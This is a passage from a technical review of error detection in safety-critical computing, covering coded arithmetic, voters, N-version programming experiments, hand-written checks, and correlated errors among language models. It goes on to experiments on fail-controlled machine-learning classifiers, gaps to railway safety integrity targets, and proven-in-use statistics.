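| With signatures and version numbers | 0.41% | 0% |

SWIFT let through between 0.1% and 8% of single errors, depending on the program, although it should stop a program before it releases a wrong result. It did worse with permanent faults in several programs, as expected when both calculations use the same circuits. In a program that searches for prime numbers, a quarter of the runs with a permanent fault ended in an undetected wrong output. The two codes with signatures let none through in any of the six programs.

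Across all the tests, the three codes missed an average of 0.96%, 0.07% and 0.03%. Schiffel used *A* = 65,521, so about 0.0015% of random errors should pass by the simple estimate of 1/*A*. Even the best code missed 20 times that share. Adding version numbers to the signatures should have improved detection, but for the antilock brake it made detection slightly worse. Schiffel found weak points in her implementation of the more complicated code, so part of the gap came from the software.

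Coding also slows programs down. Programs protected with the simplest code took 2 to 75 times as long to run as they did without protection. Adding signatures roughly doubled the running time, and adding version numbers multiplied it by another 2.6 on average.

An earlier version of Schiffel's system shows how much coding can reduce availability. It ran a program about 8,000 times under random errors, often several in one run, and never produced a wrong output. The unprotected program produced wrong outputs in 9% of its runs, but it finished with a complete and correct output in 31%, compared with 0.06% for the coded program. The coded system ran for much longer, which gave errors more time to occur, and it stopped for some errors that might have been harmless. Schiffel did not inject errors into the checker or the operations she had not yet coded, so the finding of no wrong outputs applies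 only to the rest of the system.

### A coded voter that fell short of the theory

A majority vote among three computers can hide an error in any one of them, but an error in the voting program can make the result wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore built a voter that works on coded numbers throughout. An earlier campaign injected about 171,000 faults into it with a hardware debugger and found no undetected wrong results. The researchers then simulated errors in the code itself and moved the voter to an emulator, which could reach parts of the processor that the debugger could not, and found three problems.

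The first was that coded values did not fill the computer's words exactly. Suppose a variable can hold values from 0 to 255 and *A* is 11. The largest valid code is then 2,805, but the 12 bits needed to store it can hold numbers up to 4,095. The value 187 has the code 2,057, and flipping two particular bits turns that into 3,113, which is also a multiple of 11. The checker therefore accepts it and decodes it as 283, a value the variable can never have. A range check rejects it. With *A* = 251 and longer words, adding this check reduced the share of double-bit errors that went undetected from about 1.3% to less than 0.0015%.

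The second problem was a flipped bit in the processor's flags register. To choose between two branches of a program, the processor compares two numbers and stores the result as a bit in this register. The next instruction reads the bit and jumps accordingly. If the bit flips in between, the voter takes the wrong branch and may select a wrong value that is correctly coded. This happened in 12 experiments. The researchers added a test that detects the impossible signature such a choice produces.

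Three more failures came from values that the compiler had left in the processor's registers. A fault made the program jump from the start of the vote to its end, where it found a correctly coded old value and returned it as the winner. The solution was to clear the registers before each vote.

After these changes, Hoffmann and colleagues injected every single-bit fault in their model, more than 21,000, and all 120,720 double-bit faults in the general-purpose registers. None produced an undetected wrong result. When they replaced the constant *A* = 58,659 with 58,368, which is almost the same size, 77 of the double-bit faults went undetected and produced wrong results. The binary pattern of *A* mattered more than its size here, and, as in Schiffel's calculations, the best choices were not prime numbers.

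Exhaustive injection was important because the failures were rare. There were twelve among some 8,400 register faults, or about one in 700, so a random sample of 500 would have had nearly an even chance of missing them all. The researchers sampled faults of three to five bits and found no failures, but their five-bit sample covered only 0.04% of the possibilities.

Much of the voter's protection also came from outside its code. Of 7,168 faults injected into the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, the arithmetic check caught 420 and memory protection caught 6,240, mostly because the program had jumped outside its own area. The results depend on the processor, the compiler and the operating system, so engineers who change any of these need to repeat the tests. Hoffmann and colleagues used one fixed set of input values for these injections and assumed only one fault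 per run.

An operating system can contain untrusted parts, such as device drivers, the programs that operate hardware like network cards. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2003) placed wrappers between Linux and its drivers, then injected faults into the drivers. The wrapped system recovered automatically from 99% of the faults that would otherwise have crashed Linux. This figure covers only crashes, which are easy to recognise. A driver could return a plausible but wrong sensor reading without breaking any rule the wrappers enforce.

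### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Injected design faults are less convincing, because researchers have to guess which mistakes programmers make. They can instead ask many people to write the same program and study their mistakes.

In N-version programming, several independently written versions of a program run together and a voter compares their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the common assumption that the versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each student received 15 sets of sample data with the right answers and tested the program as they saw fit. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each version, before the researchers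 ran it on a million inputs. A separate program, which they trusted from earlier use, supplied the correct answers.

The programs were good; six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. At that rate, if failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. In fact, exactly two failed together on 551 inputs, and larger groups failed on others. Eight versions failed together on two inputs, which would practically never happen with independent programs of this quality. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

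Voting still helped. Three versions with a vote failed on average 4 times in 100,000, about 17 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the expected improvement would have been more than 400 times.

Some shared failures came from programmers making the same mistake, but others came from quite different faults in unrelated parts of the programs that were exposed by the same inputs. This fits the model in which some inputs are hard for everyone. Experience did not remove the problem. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming had faults that caused failures on the same inputs as those of a student with no professional experience.

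### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis attributed the results to a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and his former students also thought that the programs had too little testing and that the six-page specification left too little room for different designs. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

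The critics pointed to their own experiment, in which six two-person teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, only two of which were identical. Later testing found five more faults, two of which were identical.

Knight and Leveson reply that this does not test independence. A voter compares outputs, and two different faults can cause wrong outputs for the same input. The UCLA papers did not report how often the versions failed, alone or together. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed the algorithms, so the programs had similar designs despite their different languages. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, later ran 20 versions of another program on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent.

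Knight and Leveson have the better argument on independence, because they had measured it and another group had reached the same result. The critics could be right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but they had not shown it. Student programs can disprove a general assumption of independence, since one clear counterexample is enough. But they are a poor guide to how often professional programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used.

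Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that the experiment counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson reply that a system which delivers no result has failed too. That is true of a fail-operational system, but a system that can safely stop rejects differing wrong answers, and only matching ones are dangerous. Their figures for joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the dangerous cases for such a system.

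### Checks written by hand

Writing a second version of a program is expensive, so programmers often add small checks to the first one instead. Each check tests whether a value is reasonable or whether two values agree, and signals an error if not. *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) compared the two approaches using eight of the interceptor programs.

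The researchers assigned 24 programmers to the eight programs, three to each, and all worked independently. The programmers first wrote checks from the specification alone, then read the program and added checks based on its code. Together they wrote more than 800 checks. The researchers then ran the modified programs to see which checks detected errors.

Thirty-four of the checks, or about 4%, were effective. A check on a fault-free part of the program has nothing to find, so the low share is not in itself a failure. But the programmers wrote only 4 of the 34 from the specification alone, and the other 30 after reading the code. Some programmers wrote much better checks than others, and some checks that could have worked were in the wrong place.

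The type of program may help to explain why the specification offered so little. The interceptor program produces 241 true-or-false values for each input. A range check cannot catch a wrong value, because "true" and "false" are both always possible. A check usually has to repeat the calculation or look at the steps that led to the answer.

The programmers found 12 of the 20 known faults in the eight programs. They found half of these 12 by reading the code, before any check detected an error during a run, so the exercise worked partly as an inspection. Developers who measure only what checks catch in operation will miss this benefit, and they cannot get it from a closed off-the-shelf program because they cannot read the code.

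The checks also revealed six previously unknown faults, which comparing the outputs of 28 versions on a million inputs had missed. The checks found them because they examined values inside the program, while voting examines only final results. An internal value can be wrong without affecting the output for any of the inputs tested. Comparing internal values between versions would be impractical because it would force all the programmers to use the same design.

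The checks did harm as well. Some raised false alarms, and some programmers introduced new faults while adding them.

One programmer wrote a complete second version of the calculation as a check. The original program failed 80 times, and the check caught 13 of those failures, a coverage of 16%. In the other 67, both versions gave the same wrong answer, so the comparison did not detect the error.

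*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, also compared voting, checks written by programmers, testing, code reading and automatic code analysis on independently written versions of one program. Most of the faults were each detected by only one of these methods, which is a reason to use several. The thesis concludes that voting is no substitute for testing.

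### Checks on thousands of contest programs

Experiments with eight or 27 programs cannot show how much the benefit of a check varies from one task to another. For *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Van der Meulen (2008) used programs from a programming contest website. People around the world had submitted more than 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems, and the site had told them only whether their answers were right. Van der Meulen ran programs for some of these problems on thousands of inputs each and calculated what would happen if he paired them or added checks.

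For reliable programs, a second version reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average, or coverage of about 99%. This is far higher than the 16% for the rewritten interceptor calculation, but the results are compatible because coverage for one pair can differ greatly from the average over many pairs. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. As programs improved, their remaining failures overlapped more, which is a disadvantage for safety-critical systems, whose developers have already removed the easy faults. Writing the two versions in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) added only a small benefit.

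Hand-written checks helped much less than a second version of the program, and their effect varied widely. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005) explain in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks* that the benefit depends on faults that nobody knows about when writing the check.

In one of the contest problems, for example, the program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1. For a given range of starting numbers, it must report the length of the longest sequence. For the range 1 to 9, the answer is 20, from the sequence that starts at 9. A reasonable check would split the range into 1 to 5 and 6 to 9, run the program on each part, and compare the larger result with the answer for the whole range.

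A common programming mistake is a loop that stops one number too early. A program with this mistake skips 9 and answers 17, the length of the sequence starting at 7. For the two parts of the range it gives 8 and 17. The larger of these matches the wrong answer, so the check passes it. The same check could catch a program that goes wrong only for long ranges, so its value depends on which mistake the programmer made.

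The 8,069 incorrect first attempts at this contest problem had 1,012 different patterns of failure, where a pattern is the set of inputs on which a program fails. Only a few patterns were common, and a check aimed at one of those could help with many programs. Most of the rare patterns would need checks that nobody would think of writing.

The evidence is mixed on whether checks remain worthwhile once a program is reliable. The 2005 study of three problems found checks most effective for unreliable programs. Van der Meulen studied more problems and found no link between a program's reliability and the benefit of checking it. He concluded that developers, who often remove checks at the end of development, should keep them. He also found that the checks did almost no harm, unlike those in the study by Leveson and colleagues. The researchers in his experiments applied the same checks to every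 program for a problem, so they had a strong incentive to get them right, whereas each programmer in the Leveson study wrote new ones.

The contest is an imperfect model of professional work. Most programs have tens to a few hundred lines, and most of the programmers were probably students. They did not learn which input had caused a failure, whereas professional developers usually do. Some people submitted the same correct program under two names, but van der Meulen found that they rarely did this with incorrect ones. He limits his conclusions to small programs, about the size of one function in a larger system.

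Van der Meulen describes a larger-scale comparison, by Les Hatton and Andy Roberts, of nine commercial packages that process seismic data. Independent developers had written them in the same language, using the same or similar published algorithms. Given identical data, the packages could disagree in the first or second decimal place, and the disagreements were not random. The professionally developed packages still contained faults, but they did not all give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would have revealed many of the errors.

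### Programs written by AI models

Several AI models can now write the versions that once required a class of students, but they may repeat the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same public code. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) compared ten language models from five families on writing and repairing programs. Some models solved tasks that others failed, so a group of models could potentially do much better than the best single one. But choosing the solution the models most agreed on often selected a mistake that several of them shared.

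Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap outside programming. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

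A comparator cannot detect identical wrong answers, so this overlap reduces its coverage. The 60% figure does not apply to programs that calculate a number, because they can be wrong in many more ways and agree by chance less often. It is more relevant to programs with a yes-or-no output, such as a decision to launch an interceptor or clear a signal, because two such programs that are both wrong about the same input must give the same answer.

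## Experiments on machine-learning components that may decline to answer

A programmer can try to check a launch decision against a specification of the right answer, but nobody can write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers train models for such tasks on examples instead of programming them by hand, so the models' limits are hard to define. A checker usually cannot establish that a model's answer is wrong. It can only look for signs of a likely error and reject the answer if they are strong enough. Researchers have to find out by experiment how reliable those signs are.

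### Signs of a likely error

The easiest sign to obtain is the classifier's own confidence score. Suppose a network-traffic monitor gives a score of 0.91 to "normal" and 0.09 to "attack". A checker rejects this answer if its threshold is 0.99 but releases it if the threshold is 0.9. A checker can also use all the scores by calculating their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is low when one class has most of the total score and high when the scores are evenly spread. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1, while scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.5, although the highest score is the same.

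The best threshold depends on the scores that the classifier gives to its dangerous errors. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022), in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, stress the distribution of false negatives, such as attacks that the classifier labels normal. If no missed attack in a large trial had a "normal" score above 0.95, engineers might release only "normal" answers scoring above that.

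A second sign is that the input does not resemble the training data. Khokhar and colleagues describe several ways to measure this in their 2026 benchmark of checkers that need no access to a classifier's internals. The simplest compares each input value with its usual range. Another uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. With their default settings, it would compress 40 sensor readings into 10 numbers and then expand those back to 40. An autoencoder learns to do this well only for data like its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input.

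A related measure tests how stable the answer is by running the classifier on the training examples closest to the new input (19 in the benchmark) and counting how many receive the same label as the new input. If only 10 of the 19 do, a small change in the input could easily have changed the answer. The measure suits tables of sensor readings better than photographs, because two photographs with similar pixels may show different things.

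The checker can also use a neural network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from its input. It can reject an input that produces an unusual pattern of activations, as the "boxes" of Bensalem and colleagues do. It can also estimate a class from each layer and reject the final answer if most layers indicate a different class. Engineers must adapt such a checker to each network design and cannot build one for a closed off-the-shelf model.

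Disagreement among several models is another sign that an answer may be wrong. Developers can train ten copies of a model on different parts of the training data. If nine give the same answer, there is less reason to doubt it than if they split five to five.

A separate model can also learn to predict errors. In the 2026 benchmark, the checker for ordinary tabular data combines eleven measurements of the kinds described above. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, uses them to decide whether to release or reject each answer. To train it, the researchers ran nine classifiers on 26 datasets and marked each of more than 13 million answers as right or wrong. The forest receives only the measurements, not the original data, so engineers can apply it to a new task without retraining it. The researchers tested it on five datasets excluded from its training, then repeated this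 with other selections. Khokhar and colleagues report that their checkers consistently rejected a significant share of the errors, and in some cases all of them.

### Nine designs and four measures

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), Khokhar and colleagues set out nine ways to build a classifier that can withhold an answer.

| Design | When it withholds an answer |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | Its own calculation yields a low trust score |
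| Watchdog timer | The classifier takes an unusually short or long time |
| Input check | The input appears corrupted, manipulated or unfamiliar |
| Output check | The highest score is too low, or the entropy too high |
| Combined check | Either the input check or the output check rejects it |
| Recovery blocks | Several checked classifiers run in turn, and none releases an answer |
| Voting | Too few of several checked classifiers agree |
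| Weighted voting | The same, but some classifiers' votes count for more |
| Stacking | A further classifier, trained on the answers and trust scores of the others, rejects it |

The experiments covered seven of these. They excluded the timer because its results depend on the computer used, and the self-checking classifier because common machine-learning software does not supply the trust score it needs.

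Four measures describe the results. The remaining errors are the share of all outputs that are wrong but that the checker lets through. The rejections are the share of all outputs that it withholds. The fall in errors is measured relative to the errors of the classifier alone, so it equals coverage. The fourth measure is the share of rejections that were real errors; the rest were false alarms.

### Results on network, train and computer data

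The experiments used tabular data from three sources. One set recorded network traffic with and without attacks, another held readings from a metro train with air and oil leaks, and the third recorded a computer system with various software errors. Each classifier had to label every record normal or abnormal. To imitate surprises in service, the training data omitted some kinds of attack, leak and software error that the test data included. The metro classifiers, for example, were trained without any oil leaks. Records of the omitted kinds made up 20% of the network test data, 12% of the metro test data and 8% of the computer test data.

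The table gives the results for a random forest with a combined check.

| Data | Errors without checker | Remaining errors | Rejections | Fall in errors | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 79% | 44% |
| Metro train | 12.6% | about 0.025% | 12.6% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Computer system | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 78% | 52% |

On the network data, the checker removed about four fifths of the errors, but more than half of the outputs it rejected were correct. The share of outputs that were both correct and delivered fell from 87.7% to 75.2%. Of the delivered outputs, 3.2% were wrong.

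The metro result is close to ideal. Khokhar and colleagues say that errors fell by a factor of almost 1,000, though a fall of 99.8% is a factor of about 500. The design of the test explains much of this result. The input check rejected all the unfamiliar records, which were 12% of the total, and the forest had misclassified nearly all the records that the check rejected. Almost all the forest's mistakes therefore involved types of failure that the researchers had withheld from its training. In service, the error rate would depend on how often such failures occurred.

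The researchers trained the input checkers to recognise unfamiliar records using two standard methods, Extra Trees and linear discriminant analysis. Both learn from labelled examples of each class, so they need examples of unfamiliar records. The paper does not specify where these examples came from. If they included oil leaks, the checker had information that the forest lacked, and the result would not apply to a failure that nobody had yet recorded. With linear discriminant analysis instead of Extra Trees, rejections on the metro data rose from 12.6% to 18.4%, and a third of them were false alarms.

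### Why one confidence threshold does not suit every model

For the output check, the researchers rejected every answer with a confidence below 0.8. The check never rejected an answer from a single decision tree on any of the three datasets. With its default settings, a decision tree keeps dividing the training data until each final group contains only one class. Any new record that lands in a group gets that group's class with a reported probability of 1, even if that class is wrong.

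The same threshold had very different effects on logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the input values into a probability. On the network data, it reduced errors from 24.5% to 1.7%, but only by rejecting 62.1% of all outputs. On the metro data, it rejected 5.6% of outputs and reduced errors only from 15.0% to 13.2%. A score of 0.8 evidently means different things for different models and tasks, so engineers have to set the threshold for each model and task.

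Khokhar and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 after looking at the experimental results. Khokhar's 2026 thesis adds that the candidates ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, and that higher values caused too many rejections and lower values too few. Choosing a threshold this way can make a checker look better than it will be on new data. It would be fairer to set the threshold on separate data, for example at the level that rejects 15% of outputs there, and then run the test once. The bias is probably modest here because the researchers used one threshold for all their classifiers rather than tuning it for each. The bias cannot explain the results for decision trees, since no threshold would have helped them.

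### Results on images

The researchers also tested four neural networks on photographs of flowers, faces and food. They rotated some of the test images, changed their colours or added noise. They altered others with an adversarial method, which changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. Altered images made up a fifth of the test data.

The table gives averages over the three image datasets for DenseNet, one of the four networks.

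| Checker for DenseNet | Correct and delivered | Remaining errors | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 78.7% | 18.1% | 3.2% |
| Output check | 62.2% | 5.1% | 32.7% |

Here the output check caught roughly three quarters of the errors, while the input check caught few. With the random forest on network data, the input check removed most of the errors, and the confidence threshold rejected only 0.1% of outputs. An engineer therefore cannot tell which check will work without testing them on the classifier and data in question.

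These networks were fairly small and had been in wide use for years, so their error rates do not represent the best image recognition available in 2025. The comparison between checkers is more informative than the absolute error rates.

### Combining several checked classifiers

Voting left the fewest errors overall, but it also gave fewer correct answers than the classifier alone, because it withheld an answer unless enough classifiers agreed.

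Recovery blocks are meant to reduce rejections by trying another classifier when one classifier's answer fails its check. Khokhar and colleagues recommend starting with classifiers that reject a lot but are rarely wrong, and ending with more lenient ones. They built two versions for the tabular data, which differed only in that the second had a plain decision tree at the end to keep the system available. The first version rejected 73% of the unfamiliar network records, 48% of the unfamiliar computer records and 98% of the unfamiliar metro records. The second rejected none of them, because every record that the stricter classifiers rejected went to the decision tree, which always outputs full confidence.

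Stacking was the only design that gave more correct answers than the classifier alone. Its final classifier learned that a rejection by the others often meant an abnormal record, and it labelled such records abnormal instead of rejecting them. This suits intrusion detection, where treating doubtful traffic as an attack is usually the safer mistake. With several classes, no class is an obvious safe default, and stacking did not do particularly well on images.

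### Unfamiliar inputs are not always wrong answers

Much research on checkers for neural networks tries to detect out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that checkers should instead be judged by the wrong answers they catch, because some unfamiliar inputs cause no errors and some familiar ones do. According to their survey, even the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard image collection, got about 9% of test images wrong when they came from the same source as its training images.

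The input check examines only the input, so it rejects the same 22.2% of records in the network data whichever classifier it protects. Khokhar and colleagues tested it with several classifiers, including naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats each input value as independent of the others.

| Classifier | Errors without checker | Rejections that were real errors | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
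| Random forest | 12.3% | 44% | 2.6% |
| Logistic regression | 24.5% | 23% | 19.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 26.9% | 7% | 25.3% |

Naive Bayes made more than twice as many errors as the random forest, but 94% of its errors were on records that the input check accepted as familiar. The check was therefore almost useless for naive Bayes, although it was useful for the random forest on the same inputs. Naive Bayes may have labelled too much traffic as an attack, which would make it right about new kinds of attack and wrong about a lot of normal traffic.

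Even the random forest handled many unfamiliar records correctly. The input check rejected 83% of these records, or about 16.6% of all outputs. Only 9.8% of all outputs were errors that the check rejected, so at least 6.8% of all outputs must have been correct answers for unfamiliar records. That is at least a third of the unfamiliar records in the test.

However, confidence scores cannot replace the input check. In tests on only unfamiliar inputs, the confidence threshold for the random forest rejected none of the network or metro records and 4% of the computer records. For DenseNet, it rejected 90% of the altered faces but only 32% of the altered flowers and 26% of the altered food. Some of the answers it accepted for altered images may still have been correct, since rotating a picture of a flower does not change which flower it shows.

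The input check's results on images are inconsistent. The check for DenseNet rejected between 83% and 99% of images in a test that used only altered ones. If a fifth of the images in the main test were altered, it should have rejected about 18% of all outputs there, but the average rejection rate was 3.2%. Until someone explains the difference, the higher figures are weak evidence that the check works on images.

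What the system should do after rejecting an input also depends on why the input is unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no class for dogs. The network cannot give the right answer, so running it again will not help. If the camera is faulty, a backup sensor may solve the problem. A pedestrian detector trained in summer may miss people in winter clothes. A cleaner image or a second camera would not fix this, but a detector that looks for faces might do better. An attacker may also paint black lines on a road so that a network classifies them as lane markings. Ferreira and colleagues warn that such deliberate changes are likely to fool a general-purpose checker too.

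### Different models often make the same mistakes

Comparing two models helps only if they make different mistakes. Khokhar and colleagues measured how often pairs of checked classifiers were both wrong about the same input. The table compares some of their averages with the rate expected if the errors were independent.

| Pair | First wrong | Second wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong in the test |
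|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree and logistic regression, tabular data | 10.4% | 8.4% | about 0.9% | 6% |
| DenseNet and Inception, images | 5.1% | 6.5% | about 0.3% | 4% |
| DenseNet and AlexNet, images | 5.1% | 5.6% | about 0.3% | 4% |

All these classifiers had an output check, and AlexNet also had an input check, so the figures cover only errors that got past the checks. Khokhar and colleagues describe the rates of shared errors as very low, which is true as a share of all outputs, but the rates are high as a share of the remaining errors. When DenseNet delivered a wrong answer, Inception was also wrong about 78% of the time. The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. As a checker for DenseNet, Inception would have been right or silent for only about a fifth of DenseNet's wrong answers.

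For images, this is an upper limit on the danger, because with seven or more classes two networks can give different wrong answers, and a comparator would then reject both. The tabular tasks had only two classes, so two wrong answers always matched.

The networks had different designs, but their errors may have overlapped because they learned from the same images and because some images are hard to recognise. If an image was mislabelled in the dataset, every network that recognised it correctly would also count as wrong. The checks probably increased the overlap, because they removed the answers each network was unsure about and left the images that the networks misread with high confidence. Van der Meulen similarly found that as ordinary programs improved, their remaining failures overlapped more.

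Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model from another company is not an independent checker either.

### The gap between measured error rates and SIL targets

Khokhar's thesis gives 10⁻⁵ as the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand for railway software at SIL 1, the least strict level. Khokhar argues that a component could meet such a limit while being correct only 20% of the time, rather than 99.999%, provided that it rejected the rest and delivered almost no wrong answers. The thesis describes this approach as "far more flexible and easy to implement".

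One experiment came close to that case. On the network data, logistic regression with a strict combined check rejected 76.1% of outputs and answered 22.8% correctly. The remaining 1.1% were wrong, about 1,100 times the limit. Rejecting three quarters of the outputs was not enough because the checker could not distinguish the remaining errors from correct answers.

The railway standard sets its limits per hour rather than per demand, so the gap also depends on how often the component gives an answer. A component that gives one output a second has 3,600 chances of an error every hour. The table compares the resulting rates with the upper limits for SIL 1 and SIL 4, which are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour.

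| Component and data | Remaining errors | Wrong outputs per hour | Gap to SIL 1 | Gap to SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, metro train | 0.025% | 0.9 | 5 orders of magnitude | 8 orders of magnitude |
| Random forest, network traffic | 2.5% | 90 | 7 orders of magnitude | 10 orders of magnitude |
| DenseNet, images | 5.1% | about 180 | 7 orders of magnitude | 10 orders of magnitude |

The comparison shows only the scale of the problem, because the numerical targets do not cover design faults such as a classifier's mistakes. The researchers also included many unfamiliar inputs in their tests, used default settings for the tabular classifiers, and did not optimise any component for a particular job. A carefully developed product should do better, but if every wrong output were dangerous, it would have to do about nine million times better than the network did to reach even SIL 1.

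The datasets were too small to demonstrate such a low error rate anyway. If a component makes no errors in *n* independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per output takes about 300,000 tests without an error. The image datasets contained thousands or tens of thousands of images, and the researchers kept 30% of each for testing. A perfect score on 3,000 images would show only that the error rate was probably below 0.1%.

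### How repeated observations and system reactions can help

The usual reply is that a single wrong output seldom causes an accident. A car approaching a traffic sign takes many pictures of it. In the earlier braking example, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s needed 50 m to stop. If its camera can read a sign from 100 m away, the vehicle has 2.5 seconds before it must brake, enough for 25 pictures at ten a second. The system can ignore a few rejections and still recognise the sign in time.

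Repetition can also reduce errors. Suppose the system acts only on three matching answers in a row, and each answer has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If errors were independent, all three would be wrong about 1.6 times in 100,000, close to Khokhar's limit for SIL 1. But successive pictures show the same object in the same light. If one error in ten has a cause that lasts through all three pictures, such as an unusual coat or a dirty lens, the system will still be wrong at least 0.25% of the time, which is 250 times the limit. Taking more pictures will not reduce this error rate.

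Waiting for another answer also takes time. Khokhar and colleagues note that railway systems treat a component as faulty if it stays silent for many cycles in a row. Suppose a component produces one output a second, with a rejection rate of 22.3% as in the network test, and rejections are independent. A system that stops the train after three rejections in a row would then do so about every two minutes. With a limit of ten, it would stop the train only about once in seven weeks, but a train moving at 20 m/s would travel 200 m before the system reacted. Rejections with a lasting cause, such as fog, would make stops more frequent.

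When a classifier declines to answer, the rest of the system can use other sources of information. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that a car that cannot confidently classify a road sign could use GPS data or alert the driver. For obstacles, the system could use a rule-based checker such as the LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex. These fallbacks help most when they fail for different reasons than the classifier does.

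A rough calculation shows how far these measures might reduce the 90 wrong outputs an hour from the network test. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, a second source caught 99% of those, and repeated observations removed nine tenths of the rest, there would be 9 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. That is one millionth of the original rate, but still nine times the upper limit for SIL 1 and 9,000 times the limit for SIL 4.

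Even this assumes that the three reductions multiply. They will not if the same fog or unusual object makes the classifier, the second source and the repeated observations all fail together. Engineers would have to measure the combined reduction on long recordings from the actual system. Khokhar and colleagues tested individual records and images, so their experiments did not measure how long an error lasts.

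## Operating records: when past use can justify an off-the-shelf component

A commercial computer or operating system may have run for millions of hours at thousands of sites before a safety engineer considers using it. In service, it has to handle whatever faults and inputs occur, not just those researchers choose for an experiment, so a trouble-free history is evidence that no laboratory can produce. A component is "proven in use" when its operating history is good enough to make up for missing evidence about how its makers developed it.

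Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's guide, explains how two standards treat such claims. Under IEC 61508, a component can comply because its makers followed the standard's methods throughout (route 1S) or, if they did not, because long experience indicates that it is safe enough (route 2S). ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has a similar option, but there the history is evidence of a low failure rate from design faults and random hardware faults combined, whereas in IEC 61508 it is evidence that design faults are under control. A sound claim needs a record of the same version being used in a similar environment by people who noticed and recorded its failures.

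### How many hours are enough

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour, and its failures are independent. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*), which is 5% when λ*T* is about 3. A component with a failure rate of 3/*T* or more would therefore have had at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record. So engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below λ need about

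*T* = 3/λ

hours without a failure. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, that is 30 million hours, or 1,000 units running day and night for about 3.4 years.

IEC 61508 requires these 30 million hours at SIL 2, although the SIL 2 band extends up to 10⁻⁶ failures an hour. Analog Devices suggests that the standard may use the strict end of the band because a component is only one part of a safety function and may get only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate. By the same rule, SIL 4 would take 3 billion hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 units running. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the 30 million hours to 12 million.

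Failures in the record increase the time needed. The general formula replaces the 3 with half of a value from the chi-squared distribution, a standard statistical table, with 2*f* + 2 degrees of freedom for *f* failures. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour it gives these figures:

| Failures in the record | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 12 million |
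| 1 | 47 million | 24 million |
| 2 | 63 million | 36 million |

For a function that acts only when called on, the number of demands matters instead of the hours. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands takes 3,000 demands without a failure. (Analog Devices gets 30,000 by dividing 30 million hours by 10,000 hours per demand, but the answer is 3,000.)

A few machines accumulate relatively few operating hours, even over decades. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls evaluating a company's claim for the US nuclear regulator that its software could be used in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One machine running for 50 years without a failure accumulates about 440,000 hours, which supports only a failure rate below 7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. It would take almost 70 such machines to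 reach 30 million hours.

### What weakens or resets the claim

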